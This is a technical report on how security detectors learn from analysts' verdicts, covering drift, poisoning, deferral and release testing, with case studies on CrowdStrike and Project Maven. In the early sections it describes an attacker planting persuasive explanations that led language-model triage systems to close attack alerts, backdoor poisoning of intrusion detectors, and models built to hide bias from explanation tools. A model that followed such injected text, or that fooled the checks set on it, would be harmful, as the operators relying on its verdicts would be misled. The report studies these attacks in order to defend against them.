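A detector that continually updates its baseline can learn to accept a harmful pattern if the change is gradual enough, because no single step looks unusual. Researchers call this frog-boiling. Dey and colleagues, at Airbus, propose that analysts judge the anomalies and that the software keep a random sample of past normal events, from which engineers can rebuild the baseline. But the sample comes from events with low anomaly scores, so it may contain an attack that already passes as normal. Engineers can also compare the current detector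 with one trained on older, trusted data. The comparison will also reveal legitimate drift, so a person must decide which changes to accept.

An attacker can also mislead the person or model that gives the verdict. In Canale's simulation, the attacker wrote plausible explanations into fields it legitimately controlled. The weaker of two commercial language models closed 56% of the attack cases it had previously kept open, within eight attempts. The stronger, Gemini 4, closed 17%. A policy that let the models close only lower-risk alerts, and only with high confidence, reduced these figures to 30% and 8%. Each test covered fewer than 30 such cases. If a team stored these mistaken closures as verdicts, the next version of its detector would learn from them.

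Other researchers have changed the training data directly to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the detector pass an attack as harmless. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) altered a tiny share of the records in a public network dataset. The table gives their results for one kind of attack, before and after a defence.

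| Training records altered | Attacks that passed | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 100% | 1% |

Only 50 records in a million make up 0.005%. Accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the backdoor. To find it, the defence trained a second model on a small set of trusted data and compared how the two models responded to changes in each feature. It then removed the parts of the network most involved in the backdoor and retrained the rest on clean data. This takes extra computing and a trusted dataset, and it can leave part of the backdoor in place, as the 26% shows.

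*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on the store of old examples that a detector reviews at each update. Giving every stored example a wrong label cut accuracy from 99.95% to 0.5%, which any team would notice. A backdoor left overall accuracy above 97% but let through 95% to 100% of the chosen attacks. That range covers only six of nine measurements, as the other three came out above 100% because the calculation sometimes counted extra errors.

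Labels from a trusted supplier are also open to attack. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack that exploits disagreements between the antivirus programs that supply the labels and the detector that learns from them. The attack succeeded on 92% of its targets on average when 13 antivirus programs supplied the labels, and on 98% when Microsoft Defender did. Existing defences reduced the Defender figure only to between 89% and 93%.

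Some detectors look up similar past records instead of retraining. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), relabelling one or two attack records as harmless barely affected such a detector. A defence that ranked suspicious records lower sometimes made results worse because it also reordered the legitimate ones.

None of these experiments planted a backdoor through working operators' verdicts, so they don't show how easily an attacker could do that. But a store of verdicts is much smaller than most training sets, and 0.005% of a store of 20,000 is one verdict.

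### Explanations that mislead

A misleading explanation can lead even a careful operator to submit a harmful correction. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) describes how an attack on industrial equipment could make both the detector's output and its explanation wrong. For example, a SHAP chart might attribute an alert to one noisy sensor. The operator would then record a sensor fault, and an engineer might exclude that sensor from future alerts. The paper presents this as a threat but does not measure how often such an attack would work.

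A supplier can also make a model look better than it is by building it to respond differently to real events and to the altered ones that LIME and SHAP use. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 by hiding a classifier's bias from both methods, and *SHLIME* (2025) builds on their work. A team that buys a detector should therefore check its explanations on real events too.

Explanations can be wrong even when no one is attacking the model. *Extending XReason* (2025) compared SHAP and LIME on network-intrusion data with a formal method that finds a minimal set of features sufficient for a prediction. Their average rank correlations with the formal method were only 0.18 for LIME and 0.14 for SHAP, although SHAP gave identical results on a second run. Some of the disagreement may arise because finding a minimal set of features is a different task from dividing the score among them. Models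 that people can read directly don't need a separate explanation, though they may be less accurate.

### Limits on what feedback can change

Ndichu and colleagues found no formal, auditable interface that uses operators' verdicts to tune a model without the risk that it will suppress more and more alerts or develop gaps that attackers control. For now, teams have to combine simpler limits, each of which has a drawback.

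| Limit | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on influence | One verdict, person or repeated event dominating an update | Good corrections take effect more slowly |
| Expiry dates on suppressions | Exclusions outlasting their reason | False alarms return and someone must review them |
| Second reviewer for broad exclusions | One person opening a large gap | Unwanted alerts continue during the wait |
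| Fixed detection rules | Feedback silencing the most serious signals | Some false alarms that verdicts cannot remove |
| Record of each label's origin | Copied or hostile labels passing as independent evidence | More data to collect and protect |

A smaller step limits the influence of each verdict. In the isolation forest, with a step of 0.1 instead of 1, it takes ten "threat" verdicts rather than one to reduce a weight to zero. A team can also cap each operator's influence on an update at, say, 100 verdicts, so that if one person gives 400, each counts as a quarter of a verdict. The cap limits the damage a careless operator or a stolen account can do, but it also gives less weight to each verdict from the most productive expert.

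A cap on each operator's influence doesn't help if an attacker provokes 400 near-identical alerts and ten honest operators reject 40 each. The software should therefore also group similar events and limit each group's influence.

A team with 600 exclusions that each expire after 180 days would have to review about three a day, which would take about half an hour at ten minutes each. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend expiry dates, and their data suggest which exclusions need a second reviewer. Of the file-path exclusions they examined, 12.3% were broad and open to an attacker without special privileges. Another 18.4% were narrow and required privileged access, so a team could reasonably leave those alone. The reviewer should also check whether any other rule covers the same attack technique.

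Fixed rules worked well in Canale's simulations. Rare, severe signals and high-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the language model could close the remaining alerts only when it was highly confident. In three two-day simulations, the pipeline detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model dismissed none of the other 25, though it dismissed four attacks in three later simulations. In the first set, the confidence requirement kept four attacks from being dismissed but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Fixed rules can preserve known signals, but they help much less with unfamiliar attacks. The pipeline detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had kept out of rule tuning, compared with 88% of attacks of familiar types.

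Each label's record of origin should show who or what supplied it, whether that person had seen the score, and whether the label comes from a new check or repeats an earlier one. If an operator's account turns out to be compromised, engineers can remove its labels and retrain, or roll the detector back to an earlier version.

The record also prevents double counting. A language model's summary might be repeated in a ticket and then in an analyst's report, so that one observation later looks like three confirmations. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to use information about where each report came from. After eight repetitions of old evidence, these models' estimates had shifted 89% to 91% less than those of models without the training, and the trained models still responded to new evidence.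 The tests used artificial reports whose origins were always stated correctly. A security team could match that only by recording origins from the start.

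## Testing an update and releasing it to a running detector

Training on accurate verdicts from trusted operators can still make a detector worse. For example, it may stop the false alerts on backups that operators complained about, but also lower the scores the detector gives to data thefts. A team therefore has to decide when an update is worth making, and test each update before relying on it.

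### What "real-time training" can mean

The phrase can refer to several kinds of change, which take anywhere from seconds to months.

| Change | Typical delay | What software can safely do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or rule | Seconds | Move the threshold within fixed bounds |
| Weights | Minutes to a week, after each batch of verdicts | Take small, capped steps and recheck known threats |
| Nightly retraining | About a day | Train and test, then release only if every test passes |
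| New model after formal testing | Weeks to months | Run the tests, but leave approval to a person |

These delays don't include the wait for verdicts, which is often longer, as it was for the Microsoft team with its one analyst.

Automation suits changes that are small, easy to reverse and unlikely to hide a threat. Operators notice the extra alerts if software lowers a threshold too far, but nobody sees the mistake when alerts disappear because it raised the threshold too far or added a broad exclusion. A person should therefore approve threshold increases and exclusions beyond a set limit. Nightly retraining is easier to automate for a small model with a narrow task, such as Google's malicious-command classifier, than for a model that covers a whole network, because the small model is much easier to test.

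### Finding out what has changed

Continuous checks such as the Page–Hinkley test can signal that a detector's scores have drifted, but they don't identify the cause. *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OWAD, a system that also identifies the events behind the drift. It works with anomaly detectors trained only on normal activity.

OWAD first rescales the detector's scores, because raw scores tend to bunch together, for instance between 0.9 and 1. For a detector whose high scores mean "normal", it replaces each score with the share of old normal events that scored lower. An event that looks more normal than 80% of the old ones gets 0.8. On this scale the old events spread evenly from 0 to 1, and new events should do the same if normal activity hasn't changed.

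Suppose that half of the new events fall in the lowest fifth of the scale, 20% in the next fifth and 10% in each of the other three. OWAD measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ new share × ln(new share / old share)

The divergence here is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) + 3 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.25. Identical distributions would give zero. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the software pools the old and new events, splits them at random many times, and recalculates the divergence for each split. If 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.25, the *p*-value is 0.003. Han and colleagues treat a *p*-value below 0.05 as a shift.

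The test needs no verdicts, but it can't tell harmless new activity from an attack. OWAD therefore searches for a small set of new events that, together with the old events that still fit, reproduces the new distribution. A person labels only that set. The operator can then see which events have newly become common and which old ones have disappeared, and decide what to do:

| Cause of the shift | Response |
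|---|---|
| Lasting harmless change, such as a software upgrade | Retrain on the new normal activity |
| Temporary harmless change, such as a one-week migration | Add an exception with an end date |
| Faulty sensor or missing log field | Repair the data and leave the detector alone |
| Attack | Investigate, and keep the events out of the normal training data |

Han and colleagues tried OWAD for 18 weeks on logs from a Chinese power-grid company. On one device, a system update around week 9 changed the order in which services started. On another, the number of users and the use of file transfers changed greatly. Some shifts came from services that operators had started and forgotten to close, and closing these would be better than teaching the detector to accept them. For one device, OWAD selected about 200 log entries, which took an operator about half an hour to label and explain.

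| False alarms | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No shift found |
| Device B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| Device C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The update removed 91% of device B's false alarms and 97% of device C's. The team had no confirmed attacks to test with, so it is unknown whether the updated detector missed more attacks. Device A's false alarms rose more than fivefold, but OWAD reported no shift because the *p*-value in week 18 was 0.257. A test of the whole distribution can overlook a change among the few most unusual events, which are the ones that raise alerts, so a team should also monitor the number of alerts.

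Early updates seem to help. On supercomputer logs, a detector updated in the first test period had an F1 score of about 0.65 in the third, while one first updated in the second period scored below 0.45 on the same data. It makes sense to run the test right after a known change, such as a system upgrade, as well as on a schedule.

Later researchers disagree about whether to wait for a shift before updating a model. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) compares its method with OWAD and with SSF, a system that keeps a memory of representative events and updates the model whether or not anything has shifted. Updating on a schedule is simpler, but every release can introduce a fault, so updating when nothing has shifted adds risk for little benefit. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025)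 addresses the same problem in networks whose connections change, where a detector can mistake a harmless new link for an anomaly.

Other methods check individual events for drift. In tests on network data, the method in *Learn to Adapt* (2022) had an F1 score of 0.94 when the researchers dropped two classes of traffic and 0.81 when they dropped four. Drift may therefore be harder to recognise when more has changed.

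### Why a detector forgets

A neural network uses the same parameters for many kinds of event, and training adjusts them to reduce errors on the current examples. If those examples include no data thefts, the network can get worse at recognising thefts. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Training a detector to raise fewer false alarms can also make it miss real attacks, even if it has only one weight. Suppose a detector multiplies the volume of outgoing data, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 2, and the threshold is 0.6. A theft with a volume of 0.4 scores 0.8 and raises an alert. Over the next month, operators reject dozens of alerts caused by backups, and training reduces the weight to 1. The same theft would now score 0.4 and raise no alert. If the detector learns continuously, each reduction may be too small to notice, and months may pass before another theft reveals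 the problem.

The simplest protection is to include old examples in every round of training, as Google does with its synthetic commands. OWAD also adds a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most to what the detector already knows:

loss = loss on the new data + λ Σ Ωᵢ (new θᵢ − old θᵢ)²

θᵢ is a parameter, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ωᵢ measures how strongly the detector's output on old events depends on that parameter. With λ at 1, moving a parameter by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the loss if Ωᵢ is 10, but only 0.001 if Ωᵢ is 0.1. Old events that no longer fit count for less in Ωᵢ, which lets the detector forget outdated patterns while it keeps valid ones.

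Han and colleagues compared OWAD's penalty with an earlier one that treats all old events alike, giving both methods the same new examples. On network traffic from a later test period, the detector had an AUC of 0.75 with OWAD's penalty and 0.52, hardly better than guessing, with the earlier one. On two other kinds of data, the difference was 0.05 or less. In a separate test, OWAD's penalty improved the F1 score by only about 2% over using no penalty. The penalty preserves what the detector has learned about normal activity, so a team that cares about particular attacks still has to test for them.

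### The release procedure

A careful release has eight steps:

1. Freeze the current version. Save the model, threshold, rules, feature calculations and training data, so that engineers can restore exactly what was running.
2. Replay known threats through the complete production software, and count the results separately for each type of threat.
3. Test on events that happened after the newest training example, not on a random split.
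4. Compare alert volume and missed threats for the old and new versions on the same events.
5. Make a shadow run, in which the new version scores live data but its output reaches neither operators nor automatic responses. It should last long enough to include weekends and other regular changes.
6. Release the new version to a small share of machines or sensors, chosen to represent the rest.
7. Watch alert counts, crashes and processing time for a fixed period before each expansion.
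8. Roll back if a measure crosses a limit that the team wrote down before the release.

Suppose a team has 200 known threats to replay and a detector that raises 1,000 false alarms a day. The team will accept an update only if it raises at most 10% more false alarms, catches at least as many threats in total, and misses at most one more threat of any one type. Engineers train one candidate on recent verdicts only and another on recent verdicts mixed with old threats.

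| Measure | Limit | Current version | Recent verdicts only | Old threats mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | At most 1,100 | 1,000 | 600 | 700 |
| All threats caught (of 200) | At least 177 | 177 | 177 | 185 |
| Password attacks (of 120) | At least 107 | 108 | 116 | 114 |
| Malicious scripts (of 50) | At least 44 | 45 | 47 | 46 |
| Data thefts (of 30) | At least 23 | 24 | **14** | 25 |

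The candidate trained only on recent verdicts cuts false alarms by 40% and catches as many threats overall as before, but it misses more than half of the data thefts, which shows only in the last row. Suppose it missed ten thefts that the old version caught and caught none that the old version missed. If the two versions were equally good, all ten differences would favor the old one only once in 1,024 times, so chance is a poor explanation. A loss of one or two thefts would be weak statistical evidence, so an engineer should look at those cases individually.

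A similar loss occurred in Han and colleagues' supercomputer test, where one existing method for handling drift cut false alarms from 2,404 to 1,508 but raised missed anomalies from 135 to 552. The F1 score still rose from 0.74 to 0.76, so a team that judged updates by F1 alone would have released the update. On the same data, OWAD reduced false alarms to 1,491 and missed anomalies to 120.

The candidate with old threats mixed in passes and goes on to a two-week shadow run. Suppose the current version also raises 650 of the candidate's 700 daily false alarms. Operators already judge those as part of their normal work, along with the alerts that only the current version raises. Any real threat among the alerts unique to the current version is one the candidate would have missed. The only extra work is reviewing the candidate's 50 or so new alerts a day, which takes about four hours at five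 minutes each. The shadow run can't reveal threats that both versions miss.

A short trial on 1% of machines can expose crashes and bursts of alerts. The team should expect about seven false alarms a day on those machines, so it could set a rollback limit of 20 and also roll back if the update causes any crash. The team would learn almost nothing about missed threats, though. If the whole network has ten threats a day, 1% of it has about one every ten days. Staging attacks on the trial machines would help test whether the update misses threats.

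Rolling back restores the old scores but doesn't recover alerts that the faulty version failed to raise. The team should therefore run the old version over the events that the faulty version processed.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

The security company CrowdStrike released a detection update for Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations. The update sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

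The update was of the fast kind and contained new matching rules for attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. It did not include CrowdStrike's AI models, because those ship with full releases of the sensor, the company's monitoring program. Full releases go through a longer series of tests.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch that had been in the software since February. The definition of the rule format listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Twelve automated test cases missed the mismatch because their rules accepted any value for the 21st input. The first rules in live use also accepted any value, and they worked. One of the rules released on 19 July required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read an input that didn't exist. Because part of the sensor runs in the core of the operating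 system, the whole computer crashed.

A separate program had checked the new rules before release, but it also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. A replay test can also miss a fault if engineers run it on a simplified copy of the detector or use examples that never exercise the changed part.

A staged release would have limited the damage, although the fault would have remained. If CrowdStrike had sent the update only to a random 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. The company would probably have noticed quickly, because machines crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant activity. Rollback would have helped less with machines that had already crashed, since a computer that keeps restarting may not stay on long enough to receive a corrected file. The share of sensors back online did not reach about 99% until 29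 July.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group and then to larger ones, waiting after each expansion. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. But most machines go without a new rule during the waits, which matters if an attack is already spreading. A team could shorten the waits in an emergency, and even an hour of testing on a small group would catch a fault like this one.

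### Field retraining in Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts find objects in drone video. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), a few days into the first field trial that December, Maven's software identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60% of the time. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80%.

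The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. Analysts corrected the software's misidentifications, which helped it learn. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, considered the first five days of a deployment especially important for this refinement.

A later account is much less favourable. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reviews a book on Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, who reports that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it with a contractor's help, and in one raid it spotted a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

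The two accounts may describe different deployments, since the 2017 article places the trial at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. They may also measure accuracy differently. If software correctly labels 80 of the 100 objects in a video but also marks 100 bushes and shadows as objects, it has identified 80% of the objects, but 56% of its detections are wrong. The 2017 article doesn't define accuracy or mention a fixed set of test footage, so some of the improvement could have come from easier video. The six updates are good evidence that the team could change a model quickly in the field, but only weakly indicate how much it improved.

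Updating every day or two leaves little time for a shadow run. That pace was more defensible in 2017, when Maven's software drew boxes on video for analysts who were already watching it, than it would be for a system that feeds targeting decisions. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven's main software platform now lets users go from a detected object to ordering a strike in one interface, where they can also check the labels that the models assign. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* recounts how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop the platform through a series of exercises. Exercises let users find faults before real operations depend on the software.

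The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's image-recognition models, now has a fast way to train models in the field and a slower accreditation process. Whitworth (2025), then the agency's director, described a field system called GAMBLER in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. He said it can train a model for a unit's needs in "hours or days, instead of months". He also said the agency had accredited two models, one of them used in Maven, since starting a pilot scheme the previous August. In 2026 the agency invited companies to submit image-recognition models for a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*.

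NGA was still using analysts' feedback in June 2026, when Rear Admiral Michael Baker, a senior official at the agency, said that it structures analysts' observations about images and returns them to its AI systems, as MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* reports. None of these accounts states how often models are now retrained, what the error rates are before and after an update, or whether a model retrained in the field within hours must be accredited again before use.

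## Dividing decisions between people and software when time is short

People can influence a threat-detection system before, during or after an event. Suppose a base's radar first detects a small drone 1,600 metres away, flying towards the base at 20 metres a second. The drone will arrive in 80 seconds. If jamming its radio link takes 20 seconds to work, the operator has 60 seconds to decide.

### Before, during and after an event

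Long before a drone appears, the base commander can set the alert threshold, choose which responses the software may use, and limit them to certain areas and kinds of target. Staff can also rehearse difficult cases, such as a drone that belongs to a television crew. During the event, an operator can approve jamming, veto it or take over the controls. Afterwards, the operator can review the recording and give a verdict, which engineers can use to tune the detector.

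If the radar first detects the drone at 500 metres, the window shrinks to five seconds, which is too short for an operator who needs 20 seconds to judge a case. But the commander still had weeks to set the limits, and the operator can still spend an hour on the recording. When the window is shorter, people therefore do more of their judging before and after the event.

People who set limits in advance can't see the event they are setting them for. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where little can confuse the sensors. He argues that they can't replace people in close ground combat, where a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. A commander would struggle to write a rule beforehand that tells the two apart.

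Judging a case afterwards helps only with later cases, and only if somebody collects the judgements. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and 10 projects are too few to represent the whole department.

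The Pentagon is trying to settle more questions about counter-drone systems in advance. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 that sets a 10-day target for the legal review of a counter-drone weapon. Under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system. The memo does not change the rules for using such systems in operations.

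### The Pentagon's request for a space and missile threat system

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, wants software that combines radar, satellite images, video and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Its request for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, had a deadline of 24 September 2026.

| Subject | What the software must do | What the request leaves open |
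|---|---|---|
| Speed | Display results within 5 seconds of the data's arrival, ideally 2 | How long the operator then has to decide |
| Load | Handle 20–30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to about 5 gigabytes | How many alerts a burst may produce |
| Evidence | Provide transparent reasoning, confidence scores and data provenance (a record of where the data came from) | How to test whether the reasoning reflects the model |
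| Learning | Capture decision-support data for workflows and for training models | Who approves an updated model |
| Control | Support analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop or automated workflows | Which decisions belong in which workflow |

These requirements don't show that any product can meet them. The unit expects applicants to demonstrate their software in an unclassified test environment. It favours applicants whose software demonstrably detects events faster and more accurately than existing systems and stays under two seconds during the largest bursts. The last preference matters because a burst is roughly 200 times the normal load and could well come during an attack. The request has precise figures for speed but none for missed threats or false alarms. The request and the Military Times account of it both predate the deadline, so neither names a winning company.

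The two-second target also limits which explanation methods can be used. PROVEX can be too slow to explain a whole alert in that time, and LIME could use most of it.

### How a queue uses up the window

Display time is often a small part of the delay, because an alert may have to wait while the operator deals with earlier ones. Suppose alerts arrive at random at an average of two a minute, and the operator takes an average of 20 seconds to judge each one. If each decision must come within 60 seconds of the alert, about 37% will be late, even though the operator is busy only two thirds of the time.

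This figure comes from a standard queueing model:

share late = e^(−(*m* − *a*) × *w*)

Here *a* is the number of alerts that arrive per minute, *m* is the number the operator could judge per minute working without a break, and *w* is the window in minutes. With *a* = 2, *m* = 3 and *w* = 1, the result is e⁻¹, or 37%. The model assumes one operator, who takes alerts in order of arrival and never drops a case, even a late one. It also assumes that judgement times are exponentially distributed, so most cases are quick and a few take very long.

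If the operator spends five more seconds reading each explanation, *m* falls from 3 to 2.4, and the share of late decisions rises to e^(−0.4), or about 67%. The effect is large because the operator's spare capacity falls from 1 alert a minute to 0.4. The average time from alert to verdict rises from 60 seconds to 150.

| Conditions | Late without explanation | Late with explanation |
|---|---|---|
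| One operator, 60-second window | 37% | 67% |
| The same, but every judgement takes exactly the average time | 17% | 54% |
| Two operators who share the queue, 60-second window | 7% | 13% |
| One operator, 5-minute window | 0.7% | 14% |

The second row shows that fewer decisions are late when cases take a regular amount of time, although explanations still make many more decisions late. Adding a second operator helps far more than removing the explanations.

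A slow display does less harm than slow reading, because display time delays each alert once, while reading time also delays every alert waiting behind it. If an alert takes five seconds to appear and the operator takes 20 seconds to read it, about 40% of decisions are late. Cutting the display time to two seconds reduces that to 38%.

With one operator and a 60-second window, explanations cut the share of timely verdicts from 63% to 33%. Even if explanations made every verdict correct, an operator who is right more than about 52% of the time without them would give more verdicts that are both correct and on time by skipping them. Software could show the full explanation only when the operator asks for it or when no other alert is waiting. The operator could also discard alerts whose window has closed, which would leave more time for the rest.

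### Deferral rules

An operator who receives fewer alerts can judge more alerts in time. In the example with explanations, an operator who receives all 120 alerts an hour judges about 40 of them in time. If software decides a quarter of the alerts, picked at random, and sends the operator the other 90, the operator judges about 53 in time. If it sends only 60, the number falls to 45 because the operator is idle more often.

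A deferral rule chooses which alerts go to a person. The simplest rule sends a person every case in which the model has low confidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that this ignores how well the person would do. Researchers therefore developed "learning to defer", which compares the model's expected performance with the person's. In the basic version that *AI, Meet Human* (2024) sets out, each case incurs the model's expected loss if the model decides and the person's expected loss if it defers. Some versions add a fixed penalty for using the person's time.

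Suppose an error costs 100 units and a review costs 4:

| Kind of alert | Software wrong | Operator wrong | Cost if software decides | Cost if operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 3% | 2% | 3 | 6 |
| Unusual administrator login | 30% | 15% | 30 | 19 |
| Odd encrypted traffic | 30% | 40% | 30 | 44 |

Only the administrator logins should go to the operator. A rule based on confidence alone would also send the encrypted traffic, which the operator judges less accurately than the software does.

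The operator's error rates are the hardest part of this table to fill in, and they change during a shift. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy first improves with practice and then falls with fatigue. Each deferred case adds to the workload, so the rule has to account for how sending a case now will affect the person's accuracy on later ones. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) estimates a person's current reliability from their recent results. A security team often learns the right answer only days later, if at all, so its record of recent results would have gaps.

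*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) applies deferral to a fraud-detection team. One model screens cases for fraud and raises alerts, and a second assigns the alerts to people who can each handle a limited number.

L2DHF, a 2025 method for ranking security alerts, also learns from feedback. Ndichu and colleagues describe its three parts: a model of which decisions analysts prefer, a rule for deferring to analysts, and a store of alerts they have checked, which is used to update the preference model periodically. L2DHF reportedly classified critical alerts better than the methods its developers compared it with, and deferred fewer cases. But Ndichu and colleagues note that the developers don't disclose those methods and report an unclear measure, "Average Precision (AP) accuracy". This makes the result hard to compare with others.

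None of these rules looks at how many cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add the length of the queue. Their rule defers a case when

(1 − *h*) × cost of an error > cost of adding one more case to the queue

where *h* is the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence. The right-hand side includes the extra delay for later cases, so it grows as the queue gets longer. If an error costs 100 and adding a case to an empty queue costs 5, the rule defers whenever accuracy is below 95%. If adding a case to a long queue costs 30, it defers only below 70%.

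The software has to estimate *h* from cases that people have finished reviewing, because it gets no feedback on the decisions it makes alone. If it used a simple average, a few lucky early results could make an unreliable model look reliable. The software would then stop deferring, and the mistake would go undetected. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate. With the settings for a run of 50,000 cases, a model that was right in all of its first 20 reviewed cases counts as only about 52% accurate. After 200 correct cases out of 200, it counts as 94% accurate.

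They tested the rule on mathematics and medical questions answered by language models. Accounting for the number of waiting cases made no difference when experts kept up, but it greatly reduced the total penalty when cases piled up. The theory assumes that the expert is always right, but Moosmann's analysts were sometimes wrong. It also adds a penalty for each moment a case waits, whereas a verdict on a missile is worthless once the time to act has passed.

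A rule that leaves more decisions to software when the queue is long has a serious weakness in threat detection. An attacker who can trigger hundreds of harmless alerts could reduce human review just before the real attack. A team could reserve some of the operator's time for the most dangerous kinds of alert, however long the queue is.

### What happens if nobody answers in time

Any system that consults a person needs a default for cases in which the answer comes too late.

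| Arrangement | If nobody answers in time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Nothing happens | Real threats continue |
| Time-limited veto | The full response goes ahead | Harmless activity suffers the full response |
| Reversible first action | A limited response goes ahead while a person decides | Small disruptions add up |

In the queue without explanations, the operator would receive 2,880 alerts a day. Suppose 10% are real threats and every timely verdict is correct. If each response needs the operator's approval, about 106 threats a day get no timely response. If responses go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, about 954 harmless events a day trigger an unnecessary response. The veto is better only if a missed threat is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary response. No default is safe for every system, because doing nothing is usually harmless when the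 alert concerns a backup but could be disastrous when it concerns a missile.

A wrong response does less harm if the first action is reversible. Software might cut a suspicious laptop off from the network for 15 minutes while an analyst investigates. If each isolation wastes 15 minutes of someone's work, the 954 mistaken ones would waste about 240 hours a day. That is much less than the roughly 1,800 hours needed to repair the 106 missed threats if each takes 17 hours, as in the earlier threshold example. Isolation also lets the analyst examine the laptop and record a proper verdict, which may be impossible if the software has deleted the suspicious program.

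The isolation needs a default for when the 15 minutes run out. If it ends automatically, an attacker can wait it out, but if it continues until someone lifts it, an attacker can shut down an office by provoking alerts. Physical defences have fewer reversible options. A base can turn a camera towards a drone or send guards to shelter, but it can't recall an interceptor that has hit its target, and interceptors are scarce.

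A team can also decide in advance which checks the software must complete before it acts. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system called C-MADF that learns from past records which steps can sensibly follow one another. It uses these sequences to build a map of permitted steps, so the software can't take a disruptive action until it has gathered the required evidence. One component then proposes responses and a more cautious one challenges them. The system decides whether to act alone or involve a person based on how much the two components agree, the strength of the evidence and the quality of the explanation.

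On a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, C-MADF detected 96.1% of the attacks and had a false alarm rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier systems. But at that rate, a million harmless events a day would produce 18,000 false alarms, far too many to act on automatically. The test used recorded data, so it doesn't show whether people would make good decisions about the cases they receive.

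### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack.

Several provisions affect how people and software share decisions:

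- The weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator for more input.
- Relevant staff must be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources.
- The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing, what they need to do themselves, and how to switch its functions on and off.
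- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. If a later version has substantially different algorithms or targets, it may need both approvals again.

Some defensive systems that leave very little time for decisions are exempt from the senior review. These systems may select and attack equipment, but not people, to protect a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks". An operator must supervise them, but the directive's policy section sets no minimum time for the operator to step in.

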